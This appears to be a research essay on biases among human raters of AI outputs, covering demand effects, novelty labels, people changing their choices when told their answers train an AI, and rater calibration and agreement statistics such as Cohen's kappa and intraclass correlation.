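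Dell and colleagues thought that many of the men believed what they said. One student who had watched two identical videos said the interviewer's had a better frame rate and sharper resolution. He may have seen what he expected, or he may have given a polite answer and then looked for reasons. Hearing the interviewer call it "my new player" could have led him to do either. The foreign interviewer's larger effect on drivers looks more like deference, since both women made the same claim about the phone. However, drivers may also have thought a foreign scientist was more likely to have built a good player, and they faced two people rather than one when she brought the translator.

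An anonymous online rater has no interviewer standing beside her, as the rickshaw drivers in Bangalore did, and she can't favour the developer's model if she doesn't know which answer came from it. On the other hand, the drivers spent only two or three minutes with the interviewers and never dealt with them again, while a contractor may depend on the same developer for months of work. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, who could put questions to the researchers in a chat room, probably felt more pressure to please them than an anonymous worker would, but less than a rickshaw driver did.

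Students mostly chose the better video when it was obviously better, and the bias could influence their choices most when the two were equally good. This matters for AI ratings because developers often compare successive versions of one model, whose answers may differ very little.

### Evidence that online participants seldom comply

Large online experiments have found much smaller effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk and a survey company. In one, participants read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally. Some saw a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. The original researchers were testing whether this version made people more willing to allow the rally.

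Mummolo and Peterson told some randomly chosen participants what the experiment was about or what the researchers expected to find. On average, this did not change the results. They also offered some participants money to answer as the researchers expected. This sometimes moved the results in the expected direction, but had no detectable effect when they pooled all the experiments.

Workers on Mechanical Turk might try hard to please researchers, because they need good approval rates to keep getting tasks. But they may not know what the researcher wants, since they never meet the researcher, whose tone and manner would reveal much of the study's purpose in a laboratory. They also see only one version of the material, so they would have to work out what other people saw before they could help prove the hypothesis.

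That last protection is weaker for a rater, because a rater who hears that model A should win knows exactly how to help. The political experiments also measured a difference between two groups, so a hint that made both groups slightly more tolerant of the rally would have left that difference unchanged. But a nudge towards model A directly increases the share of raters who choose it.

Another objection is that participants may not have been paying attention. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) relays this explanation from a researcher named Sood, who had found answers on Mechanical Turk to be very noisy. If he is right, the reassuring results may not apply to trained raters who read every instruction.

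More recent work partly answers him. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told a random subset of 2,254 people on the research platform Prolific what a study was meant to show. The participants then divided money with another person, judged a moral dilemma or went through an exercise meant to change their attitudes to a group. Those who received the information changed their beliefs about the hypothesis, so at least some of them had read and understood it. The researchers found no evidence that the information changed their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

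*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could manufacture a result by using cues to push the two sides of a comparison in opposite directions. The researchers gave strong cues to laboratory participants and to workers from Prolific and Mechanical Turk. All three groups responded very little, and there was no evidence that the cues removed or reversed a real difference. In AI evaluation, even a small response could still change which of two almost equally good models is rated higher.

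All of these experiments are about money, politics or morals, and none asked people to compare AI outputs. They make it unlikely that every online rater behaves like the drivers in Bangalore, but they are less informative about contractors who know the developer well.

### Putting limits on a demand effect

Participants will always form some idea of what a study is for, so researchers can't create a condition with no cues. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) propose deliberately signalling to some participants that the researchers want a higher response and to others that they want a lower one, then measuring how much the answers change. If these signals are at least as strong as any the study gives unintentionally, the answer participants would have given without any signal should fall between the two results.

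Suppose a developer asks three randomly chosen groups of raters to compare answers from model A and model B, with the models' names visible. The groups receive the same instructions except for one sentence. The figures in this example are invented.

| Added sentence | Share preferring model A |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| We expect raters who see these instructions to choose A more often than they normally would | 63% |
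| We expect raters who see these instructions to choose B more often than they normally would | 54% |

The developer wants to know the share who would choose A if nobody cared what the researchers wanted. Call it *a*. The method puts it between the results of the two pushes:

54% ≤ *a* ≤ 63%

A hidden cue in the neutral instructions would make the 58% at most 4 points too high if it favoured A, or at most 5 points too low if it favoured B. Either way, more than half of raters would still prefer A.

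The calculation ignores sampling error. With 300 raters in each group, making one choice each, the 95% confidence interval around the 54% runs from about 48% to 60%, so the developer could not rule out a tie. With 2,000 in each group it runs from about 52% to 56%.

One of the method's two main assumptions is that people don't, on average, do the opposite of what the researcher wants. The developer can check this by seeing whether the neutral result lies between the other two, and at 58% it does. De Quidt and colleagues also tested the assumption by having the same people do a task twice, adding a direct request the second time. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the other way.

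The other assumption is that the deliberate cue outweighs the hidden ones, and nobody can check this directly. In de Quidt and colleagues' model, a participant's belief about what the researcher wants is a number from −1 to +1. Let +1 mean that she is certain the researcher wants A, and −1 that she is certain the researcher wants B. A hidden cue of strength *p* towards A and a deliberate cue of strength *q* towards B combine to give this belief:

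(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

If the hidden cue toward A has a strength of 0.3 and the deliberate cue toward B has a strength of 0.5, the combined result is −0.24. The rater now thinks the researcher probably wants B, so her choice should fall below her natural one and give a valid lower limit. If the deliberate cue has a strength of only 0.2, the result is +0.11. She still thinks the researcher probably wants A, so the supposed lower limit is too high.

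de Quidt and colleagues tried the method on 11 standard economic tasks with about 19,000 people online. They used a weak cue like the sentences in the example, and a strong one that began "You will do us a favor if". With weak cues, the gap between people pushed up and people pushed down averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With strong cues it averaged 0.6. The invented gap of 9 percentage points is about 0.18 standard deviations, a little more than their average for weak cues.

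The most blatant request had the largest effect, which counts against Orne's suspicion that obvious cues backfire, at least in these tasks. The size of the danger therefore depends on which cue resembles real working conditions. In their 2017 working paper, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth emphasized the strong requests and saw "significant potential for bias". In the later version, they treat the weak cues as the better guide to ordinary experiments and conclude that demand effects are probably modest. That seems reasonable for an anonymous survey, but the situation of a contractor whose project lead keeps saying how much the team wants the new model to sound less preachy may be closer to the strong request.

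The working paper also reports that women responded more to the strong requests than men did, and that attentive people may have responded more than inattentive ones. Playing for real money made little difference. If attention does increase the response, screening for careful raters could select people who respond more to hints about what the researchers want.

Bounding also works for a difference between two conditions, such as the effect of announcing a review. In the hypothetical trial described earlier, 60% of raters who expected a review chose the hedged answer, compared with 45% of those who did not. The announcement might suggest to raters that the researchers want caution. Suppose deliberate cues move the reviewed group between 57% and 63%, and the other group between 43% and 48%. The smallest possible effect is then 57 − 48 = 9 points, and the largest is 63 − 43 = 20 points. The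 developer could say that the review had some effect beyond hinting that the researchers want caution, but the size of that effect would be uncertain.

When the method is applied to AI ratings, raters may take "We expect A to win" as expert evidence that A is better. Economic games mostly avoid this problem, because telling people how much money the researcher expects them to give away doesn't tell them what the money is worth. The gap between 54% and 63% could therefore include an expectancy effect as well as a demand effect. The bounds may even fail if the sentence changes how raters do the task, for instance by making them check A's claims more closely than B's. De Quidt and colleagues acknowledge that a cue can invalidate the bounds if it changes how people interpret the task.

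### When a label changes what people see

Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, tested how much the label "new" alone affects people's evaluations. They gave 48 people two computer mice, two keyboards, two search engines and two AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour or font and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers varied which version had which label and which came first.

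Up to 77% of participants preferred the version labelled "new", depending on the pair. Participants rated the search engine up to 7.1% higher when it had that label. For the chatbots, they rated the version they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the other. That figure is harder to interpret, because people would rate the chatbot they preferred higher even without a label. People who were generally keen on technology were no less susceptible to the bias.

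Performance changed less than opinion did, but participants missed their targets 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse. Wanting to please the researchers might explain praise for the mouse, but it explains better aim less easily, though people may have tried harder with a device they thought was the researchers' latest. The study can't fully separate expectancy from demand, because participants could easily guess that researchers who build new tools hope people will like them.

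Ma and colleagues compare the bias to a placebo effect, and describe several earlier experiments in which people responded to AI that wasn't there. Denisova and Cairns led players to believe that a game contained adaptive AI, and the players thought the game had improved. Kosch and colleagues falsely told people that a system was helping them with sophisticated adaptive AI, which raised their expectations and changed their evaluations. Descriptions can also influence how people respond to real AI. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that people interacted with an AI and perceived it differently depending on whether they had heard that it was caring, manipulative or neutral.

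Placebo effects of this kind could also occur in raters who work with an AI assistant. A rater who believes a capable system has already checked an answer for mistakes may feel more confident in her choice without being more accurate. This is an extrapolation, because the participants in the experiments were using a system, not labelling preferences.

A label saying that an AI wrote a text could raise or lower ratings, depending on whether the reader thinks of AI as knowledgeable or as prone to making things up. In most preference labelling, the AI label should matter less than the word "new", because the rater knows that both answers come from AI, so any general liking or distrust applies to both. It matters more when a developer compares a model's answer with one written by a person. In the mole example, a reader might forgive a doctor for "probably not" but object to the same words from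 a machine. To measure this effect, researchers would have to show the same text under both labels, assigned at random.

### Which safeguards remove which cues

Developers can remove many of these cues cheaply, but each safeguard deals with only some of them.

| Safeguard | Cue it removes | What can still influence the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Hide model names and shuffle the order of answers | Which answer is new, or comes from the developer's own model | A recognisable style, or an answer that names its maker |
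| Use neutral instructions | Statements about which model or result the team hopes for | The rating criteria and the worked examples |
| Use staff who don't know which model is which | Hints in conversation, feedback and replies to questions | Staff opinions about what a good answer looks like |

Neutral wording improved the answers in the second Bangalore experiment, even with the same interviewers. When they left out the phrases connecting them with a phone, 38 of 50 drivers and 47 of 50 students chose the better video. But the difference between the videos was obvious, and neutral wording may not be enough when raters compare two models that are hard to tell apart.

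Hiding the models' names counters both demand and expectancy effects, because a rater who can't identify the new model can't favour it or expect more of it. Anthropic partly did this in its early red-teaming, where workers didn't know which of several models they were attacking. Raters who have worked on a project for months may still recognise a model by the headings, length or recurring phrases of its answers. A developer can test for this by asking them to guess which of two answers came from the new model. If they guess right much more than half the time, hiding the names has not worked.

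Staff who talk to raters need the same treatment. If a contractor asks in the project's chat room whether "probably not" is too blunt for a medical question, a researcher who knows that the new model writes that way may defend the phrase without meaning to favour the model. Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to dissociate themselves from any particular design, and to ask for facts rather than opinions where they can. Asking a rater whether an answer tells the patient to see a doctor within a week leaves her less room to please the researchers than asking her which answer is better.

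Researchers can also ask raters afterwards what they thought the study was for. Orne warned that both sides have reasons to avoid an honest answer, because the participant doesn't want to spoil the data by having known too much and the researcher doesn't want to discard the data. Open questions from somebody with no stake in the result should work better than leading questions that invite raters to say they didn't know which model was the researchers' own.

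Misleading raters about the purpose is harder to justify. Mummolo and Peterson suggest that deception may be unnecessary in many surveys, because their participants responded so little to being told the true purpose. If deception teaches raters to distrust researchers, they will also start looking for the real purpose behind every instruction. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review of research in experimental economics, concludes that good design is normally enough and that bounding works well where doubts remain.

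Some cues can't be removed because they are part of the job. Telling raters that their answers will train an AI gives them a purpose of their own, and telling red-teamers to look for harm leads them to expect it. Criteria that put safety first have a similar effect, because a rater who has read them can tell which of the two mole answers sounds more like what the developer asked for, even when the model names are hidden.

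## What people do when told their answers will train an AI

A rater who knows that her labels will train an AI may try to influence what it learns, regardless of what the researchers hope to find. Suppose she would rather read a blunt answer about a mole herself, but thinks an AI should be more careful with strangers. She can choose only one answer. If she picks the hedged one for its effect on the AI, she is labelling strategically, which means using the label to steer the system rather than to report which answer she finds better. She isn't being dishonest unless the instructions made clear whether to record the answer she likes or the one she wants the AI to learn from.

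Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, of Washington University in St. Louis, have run the main experiments on whether people choose differently when they think an AI will learn from their choices. Their participants bargained over money and did not rate text.

### Giving up money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, two people divide a sum of money, say $10. The proposer suggests a split, and if the responder accepts it, both receive their shares. Otherwise, neither receives anything. A responder who refuses $2 gives up that money to deny the proposer $8. Somebody who cared only about money would take any offer above zero, but responders tend to refuse offers below about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that unfair offers make people angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

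In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people from Prolific play 24 rounds as responders, half with an AI proposer and half with a human one. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. Of the 213 people whose choices they analysed, a randomly chosen 110 were told that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a follow-up session. The other 103 were told about the follow-up session but not about any training.

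People who thought they were training an AI refused more of the unfair offers (*p* = .01). The gap between the groups was about 0.36 standard deviations, calculated from the test statistic. The groups showed no detectable difference on fair offers. Whether an offer came from the AI or from a person made no significant difference.

The refusals may have made financial sense. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid a bonus of 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so refusing $2 cost 10 cents if that round was picked and less than half a cent on average. In the follow-up session, the rate would rise to 15%. If a few refusals taught the AI to offer $5 instead of $2, the participant stood to gain 45 cents in whichever later round counted.

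Treiman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with three groups. In one, 127 people expected to encounter the AI they trained; in another, 107 were told that only other participants would encounter it; and a control group of 101 heard nothing about training. Both training groups refused more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ detectably from each other. Both also refused more of the offers that counted as fair, mainly those of $4. People in the training groups seem to have raised the minimum they would accept, not just started refusing more of the lowest offers, although the first experiment showed no such change at $4.

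Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want AI to be fair even when they gain nothing from it. They also mention a less selfless possibility, that participants trained the AI fairly for others because they expected others to do the same for them. But TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports similar results when participants learned that nobody in the study would meet the AI after its training. This counts against the less selfless explanation. A refusal couldn't protect anyone in the study from that AI either, though some participants may have imagined people outside the study using it.

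Self-interest mattered more in an online experiment that used dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide the money and the other has no say. Participants who knew their choices would train an algorithm that affected later participants' earnings were more generous only when the algorithm might also harm them. A possible explanation is that refusing an insulting offer satisfies anger, while giving money away in a dictator game does not, so people may need a stronger reason to give.

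### A change that lasts

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Across the five experiments, people who thought they were training an AI changed their choices to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit.

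The researchers also invited participants back for a second session, two or three days later according to *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a St. Louis Post-Dispatch story republished by Government Technology. This time everyone was told that their responses would not train an AI, but the people who had trained one in the first session kept playing the same way. Treiman and colleagues take this to mean that the new behaviour had become a habit. However, about five minutes of play is a short time to form a habit, and people may have remembered what they did and wanted to be consistent.

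Either explanation makes the effect harder to measure in raters. Telling a contractor that today's labels won't be used for training may not restore her ordinary judgement, because she may keep applying the standard she adopted when they were. A study that compares the same raters with and without a training purpose therefore has to start some of them without it. The finding also raises the possibility that professional raters judge AI answers differently at home, but these experiments didn't include any.

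### Intuition or calculation

In the experiments described so far, the AI was learning to make offers, so refusing a low one could pay off later. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed the roles. Participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other participants would make in a follow-up session. A participant who expects to be the proposer will earn more later if the AI accepts low offers, so she should accept them during training, which also earns her money immediately. In three experiments, people training the AI still refused unfair offers.

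Treiman and colleagues interpret the refusals as a sign that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (2015) gives this reading some support, because responders in its experiments refused more unfair offers when they had to decide under time pressure. But the refusals are only indirect evidence of how people thought. They suggest that people weren't carefully pursuing money, but someone could still have thought at length, decided that an AI that gives in to stingy people sets a bad example, and refused for that reason.

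The researchers did not ask participants in the 2024 experiments about their motives. Kool told WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out". If he is right, "strategic" overstates what they did. The mention of AI training may have made them think about fairness, and they may have acted on that thought without planning what the AI should learn. For anyone trying to correct the effect in raters, a clear explanation of how the developer uses labels might change the choices of a rater who is planning, but would probably do less for one who is just reacting.

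### Watched, or given a purpose

Before each offer in the 2023 experiments, the training groups saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI", and a webcam icon stayed in the corner of the screen with the offer. The control group saw no webcam, so these two experiments can't show whether people refused more offers because they were training an AI or because they felt watched.

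The later work partly separates the effect of feeling observed from the effect of believing that one is training an AI. Government Technology reports that the researchers removed the on-screen icon in one experiment so that people would feel less observed, and that participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer, so the icon was evidently not necessary. But an AI can learn only from recorded choices, so anyone who believes they are training one also believes that their choices are recorded. The control group presumably knew that the researchers kept their answers too, but had nothing on the screen to remind them. A cleaner test would remind both groups that their answers are recorded and tell only one group that an AI will learn from them.

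A demand effect is a less likely explanation. Participants saw only one version of the game and would have had to guess that the researchers expected more refusals. The gap is also large compared with the 0.13 standard deviations that de Quidt and colleagues found between people given weak cues in opposite directions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because averaging each person's choices over many rounds removes noise and makes a gap look bigger in standard deviations.

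It's also unclear how much depends on the learner being an AI, because the 2023 experiments had no group whose choices would teach a person. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) compared AI and human predictors, though not learners. Participants could give up a guaranteed reward and take only a second box, whose contents supposedly depended on a prediction of their choice. Across several scenarios, they did so in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI made it, and 36.6% when a human expert did. Since people responded to both predictors, and somewhat more to the human, raters might also change their labels as readily for a human trainee as for a model.

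Playing against an AI can also change behaviour. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people made choices that lowered payoffs in five economic games, including the ultimatum game, when an AI decided for the other side. Playing against an AI can't explain the training effect, because the training and control groups in the 2023 experiments faced AI proposers equally often.

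### From bargaining to labels

The conclusion is weaker for comparing two medical answers than for splitting $10, for several reasons. The most important is probably that raters disagree about how cautious an AI should be. In the ultimatum game, nearly everyone who wants to teach fairness will refuse low offers, so individual changes add up to a difference between groups. But suppose that, once raters hear about training, 15 in every 100 switch from the blunt mole answer to the hedged one and another 15 switch the other way. Then 30% of raters have changed their label, but the share choosing each answer stays the same, so an experiment that compared only averages would not detect the change.

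However, the effect could be at least as large among raters if we consider only what people give up. Participants gave up a very small amount of money to steer the AI, and Treiman and colleagues note that larger sums might have made them less willing. A rater usually earns the same whichever answer she picks, so she loses nothing by steering the AI unless a reviewer marks her down for it.

The participants also did not know how the AI would learn. It might have copied what people seemed to find fair, or worked out the lowest offer they would accept. Treiman and colleagues expect people to adapt to what they hear about this, for example by becoming more punitive if the AI aims to maximise its own earnings. The result therefore depends on what participants assumed, and a rater who only vaguely understands reward models has to make assumptions too. She may reject a sound answer over one clumsy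 phrase if she thinks the system will copy the winning answer word for word, or overlook the phrase and vote for the tone if she thinks it learns a general level of caution.

Ordinary users are not a clean baseline either. In the Post-Dispatch story that Government Technology republished, Treiman says she got the idea for the research from her own habit of swiping quickly past some social media videos so that the algorithm will show her fewer of them. A person who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down may also be trying to change what it shows them in the future.

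The Treiman experiments all come from the same three researchers and use one game. The related studies are about sharing money, playing against an AI or choosing boxes. None of these studies compares raters of language-model outputs who believe a model will learn from their labels with raters who don't. The studies make it plausible that a stated training purpose changes preference labels, but they give no basis for predicting by how much or towards which answer.

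### What each motive would do to a label

A rater may want to teach the AI an ideal. Treiman's example is driving. People who knew they were training a self-driving car might drive with extra care, and in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that learned from them could be more dangerous than one that drove like everybody else. With the two mole answers, a rater who thinks an AI should never act as a doctor would choose the hedged one, even if she would have wanted the blunt one for herself, and a rater who is tired of evasive chatbots would choose the blunt one.

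Raters who want AI systems to behave a certain way may also exaggerate their preferences. For example, a rater might compare a blunt answer with a hedged one for each of 100 medical questions and find the blunt answer better for 60 of them. If she believes that AI systems hedge far too much, she may choose the blunt answer all 100 times to push the AI harder toward bluntness. Her labels then no longer show which 40 questions deserved a hedge, and those may include the ones where a blunt answer was dangerous.

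Not everyone who wants to shape an AI wants to improve it. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. These users were unpaid and unsupervised, so the case doesn't show how contractors behave.

Self-interest could bring raters' labels closer to the preferences they have in routine use. A rater who expects to ask the finished system about her own health has reason to choose the answer she would want to receive, perhaps the blunt one. However, a participant in the ultimatum game could imagine an AI that learned from her alone, while a contractor is one of dozens or hundreds of raters, so her labels will barely change the product she uses later. She has a more immediate interest in keeping her contract, which gives her reason to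 choose whichever answer she thinks the reviewer prefers.

A rater who wants to appear responsible will probably choose the hedged answer, because nobody is likely to blame her for sending a patient to a professional. This motive should weaken if she is sure nobody can trace the label to her, but it may not disappear, since people also like to think of themselves as responsible.

Raters could therefore give the same hedged label out of principle, worry about a contract or a wish to look careful. Even without knowing the motive, developers can learn something by asking separately which answer a rater would rather receive and which the AI should learn to give. Asking the same rater both questions might suggest to her that her answers should differ, so it would be safer to assign each rater one question at random.

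## How raters are calibrated and how consistent they are

Calibration brings raters' judgements into line with a shared standard. A developer who wants every rater to answer the same question, such as which answer an AI should learn to give, has to teach them what that question is. Calibration can correct mistakes, but it can also replace a rater's own view with the developer's. The rater may then apply the developer's view even when nobody is watching, in which case comparing watched and unwatched raters would not reveal the change.

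### From screening to rechecks

Calibration usually starts with a screening test before the paid work begins. OpenAI's test, for example, had a soft cutoff at 75% agreement with the researchers. Such a test keeps out people who don't read the answers or can't follow the instructions, but it also selects for taste. On a test with 20 questions of fact and 20 of tone, two applicants might each get 18 of the factual questions right, while one agrees with the researchers on 15 of the tone questions and the other on only 9. They would score 83% and 68%, so only the first would pass, although both are equally good at spotting errors.

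The new raters then get written guidelines on what to look for. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could label very consistently and still be measuring something different from the others. A clear definition fixes that. But a guideline such as "medical answers should make clear that an AI cannot diagnose" goes beyond defining a word and settles the choice between the two mole answers before the rater has read either.

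On practice items, the rater applies the guidelines and compares her ratings with the developer's ratings and explanations. She may discover that she has overlooked a requirement, or that she gives 5 out of 5 to responses that everyone else gives a 3. But if the developer usually rates the hedged response higher, she may also learn to prefer hedging in general, even if the developer picked those items for some other reason.

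Raters may also discuss the items they disagreed on. Sometimes one of them has noticed a false claim that the others missed, or the guidelines turn out to be ambiguous and need rewriting. But no fact can settle how much caution is too much, and there the project lead or the most confident rater is likely to win the argument. The developer can limit their influence by keeping the labels raters gave before the discussion and letting raters end it without agreeing.

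Once the paid work begins, gold items help show whether a rater is still paying attention, apart from any effect of announcing them. But if the answer key for the mole comparison is just the project lead's preference, a rater who picks the blunt answer loses points for disagreeing and soon learns to hide that opinion.

Feedback can help or harm in the same way. A note explaining that an answer misstated the risk of melanoma makes the rater better at her job, but she learns only what to choose next time from a note that says "too blunt, choose the safer one." Over months, small corrections can add up to unwritten rules that the developer never decided on.

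The developer can check for this kind of drift later by bringing back old practice items to see whether raters still apply its standard, or by showing each rater items she has already labelled to see whether she still agrees with herself. The second method needs no answer key, so it doesn't expose her to anyone else's view. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 items at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to find someone who answers at random but not to rank careful raters. A rater who agrees with herself 70% of the time in the long run could easily match on anywhere from 10 to 18 of 20 repeats.

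### Agreement and chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It is easy to understand, but it can mislead when one judgement is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each flag 10 of the same 100 outputs as harmful, and they give the same judgement on 90. Their agreement is 90%, but of the 15 outputs that at least one of them flagged, they both flagged only 5.

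| | Second rater flags | Second rater doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First rater doesn't flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters agreed on 90 outputs, 85 of which neither had flagged. At least one rater flagged the other 15, but both flagged only 5 of those. A rater who never flagged anything would also agree with the first rater 90% of the time.

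Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement between two raters with the agreement they would reach by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater flagged outputs at her usual rate regardless of their content. In the example, both would flag an output 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both would pass it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.82.

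*κ* = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The colleague who never flags anything gets 0. In a preference task where each answer wins about half the time, chance agreement is only 50%, so the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Neither measure can show whether the raters are right. If the guidelines teach a whole team to choose whichever medical answer begins with a disclaimer, the team will agree almost perfectly, but patients may still be better off with the other answers. Raters can also agree because they all use the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. Checking whether they are right requires a separate standard, such as what patients did after reading the answer.

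### How much raters of AI outputs agree

Agreement in the early preference datasets was modest. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) puts agreement between researchers and annotators at 63% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of crowdworkers' choices between two AI replies. That is a kappa of about 0.26, assuming chance agreement of 50%. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT contractors for agreement with the researchers, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second, unscreened group agreed about 77% of the time, so the screening did not obviously make contractors agree more with one another.

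Agreement figures from 2026 range from almost perfect to below chance, partly because the tasks differ so much. Agreement tends to be high when raters check an answer against a specific rule. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), three pairs of annotators judged whether AI responses contained a particular violation from a rubric. They agreed on 88.9% of 90 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.76. The percentage is almost the same as in the worked example, but the kappa is much higher. Together, these figures imply that chance agreement was only about 54%, so violations must have been much more common than one in ten.

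How a study treats ties can matter even more. People who compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they chose opposite winners in just 10% of cases. In the remaining 46%, one person called a tie and the other chose a winner. A developer could therefore report either 44% or 90% agreement for the same labels, depending on whether those cases count as disagreement.

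Agreement between raters also depends on which items they rate. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters compared 23 pairs of responses, 21 of which the researchers had picked because AI models disagreed about them. Agreement on which response was better ranged from 40% to 100% across pairs. The researchers warn that pairs selected this way can't show how often people disagree about ordinary responses.

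When raters give scores instead of choosing a winner, researchers often report an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or noise. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.57 for four raters who scored simulated hearing consultations by an AI and by human audiologists. That is only moderate agreement on the scores, but the raters largely agreed about which did better. All four gave the AI higher scores on average, and when the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI did better in 107 of 115 comparisons.

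Nine annotators scored AI answers for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and the average correlation between any two annotators' scores was 0.967. Agreement this close suggests that the answers differed greatly in quality or that the annotators shared very definite criteria, but it doesn't show that users would have scored the answers the same way.

Experts can disagree even when they use the same rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a calibrated eight-factor rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. Their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum acceptable level. On one factor, another measure of agreement was negative, meaning they agreed less than expected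 by chance. They disagreed most about responses to suicide and self-harm, where developers most need reliable labels.

Intraclass correlations fall when the items are of similar quality, as replies from four recent models may well have been. But that similarity can't explain why some psychiatrists consistently rated higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies, which were putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, and taking account of their culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement would not remove such disagreements. Three people are too few to show how divided psychiatrists are in general. But if the developer had kept calibrating these three until they agreed, it would in effect have chosen one philosophy over the others, and no one could have seen that choice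 from the final agreement figure.

Published agreement figures may also be too favourable, because teams with low agreement have less reason to publish it. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on training AI from human feedback, most of which did not report agreement in their methods.

### Whether raters agree with themselves

Disagreement between two raters need not mean that they have different values. Each of them might also disagree with herself on another day.

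*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct recent test of rater consistency. Participants compared two AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. When they had called an answer "much better", they chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, chance could explain this gap, but it led the researchers to use only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

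Although these participants were paid, they judged answers to their own questions, which is much closer to routine use than most labelling. Their inconsistency is therefore unlikely to come from having to guess what another user wanted.

A simple calculation shows how much disagreement this instability could produce. Suppose that, for every pair, a rater has an 80% chance of choosing one particular answer whenever she sees it. She will make the same choice twice with a probability of

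0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Two raters with the same leanings would also agree only 68% of the time. The low agreement in HH-RLHF (63%) could therefore be largely due to raters having weak preferences rather than opposing ones, although the two studies used different tasks and the calculation ignores ties.

Judgements of images can be unstable too. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some AI-generated images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two rounds, which penalises small changes less than large ones, was 0.54, and most changes were between neighbouring scores. One annotator may not be typical, and some of the changes may reflect a real shift in taste rather than inconsistency.

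A person's disagreement with other raters is partly consistent. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) studied how people rated the emotional qualities of written scenarios, not AI outputs. The researchers split each person's ratings in half and tested whether the person departed from the consensus in the same way in both halves. The correlation was 0.66, far higher than expected by chance. It might partly reflect how people use a rating scale, since someone who always gives high scores will depart from the consensus the same way in both. Still, it is a reason not to treat every unusual rating as noise.

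### Inconsistency in two AI datasets

Most preference datasets don't show the same item to the same rater twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two in which raters had at least judged very similar items. In PRISM, people scored AI replies in their own conversations. The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people from Prolific saw 150 requests that somebody might send to an AI, without any AI answers, and scored them from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (greatest potential harm).

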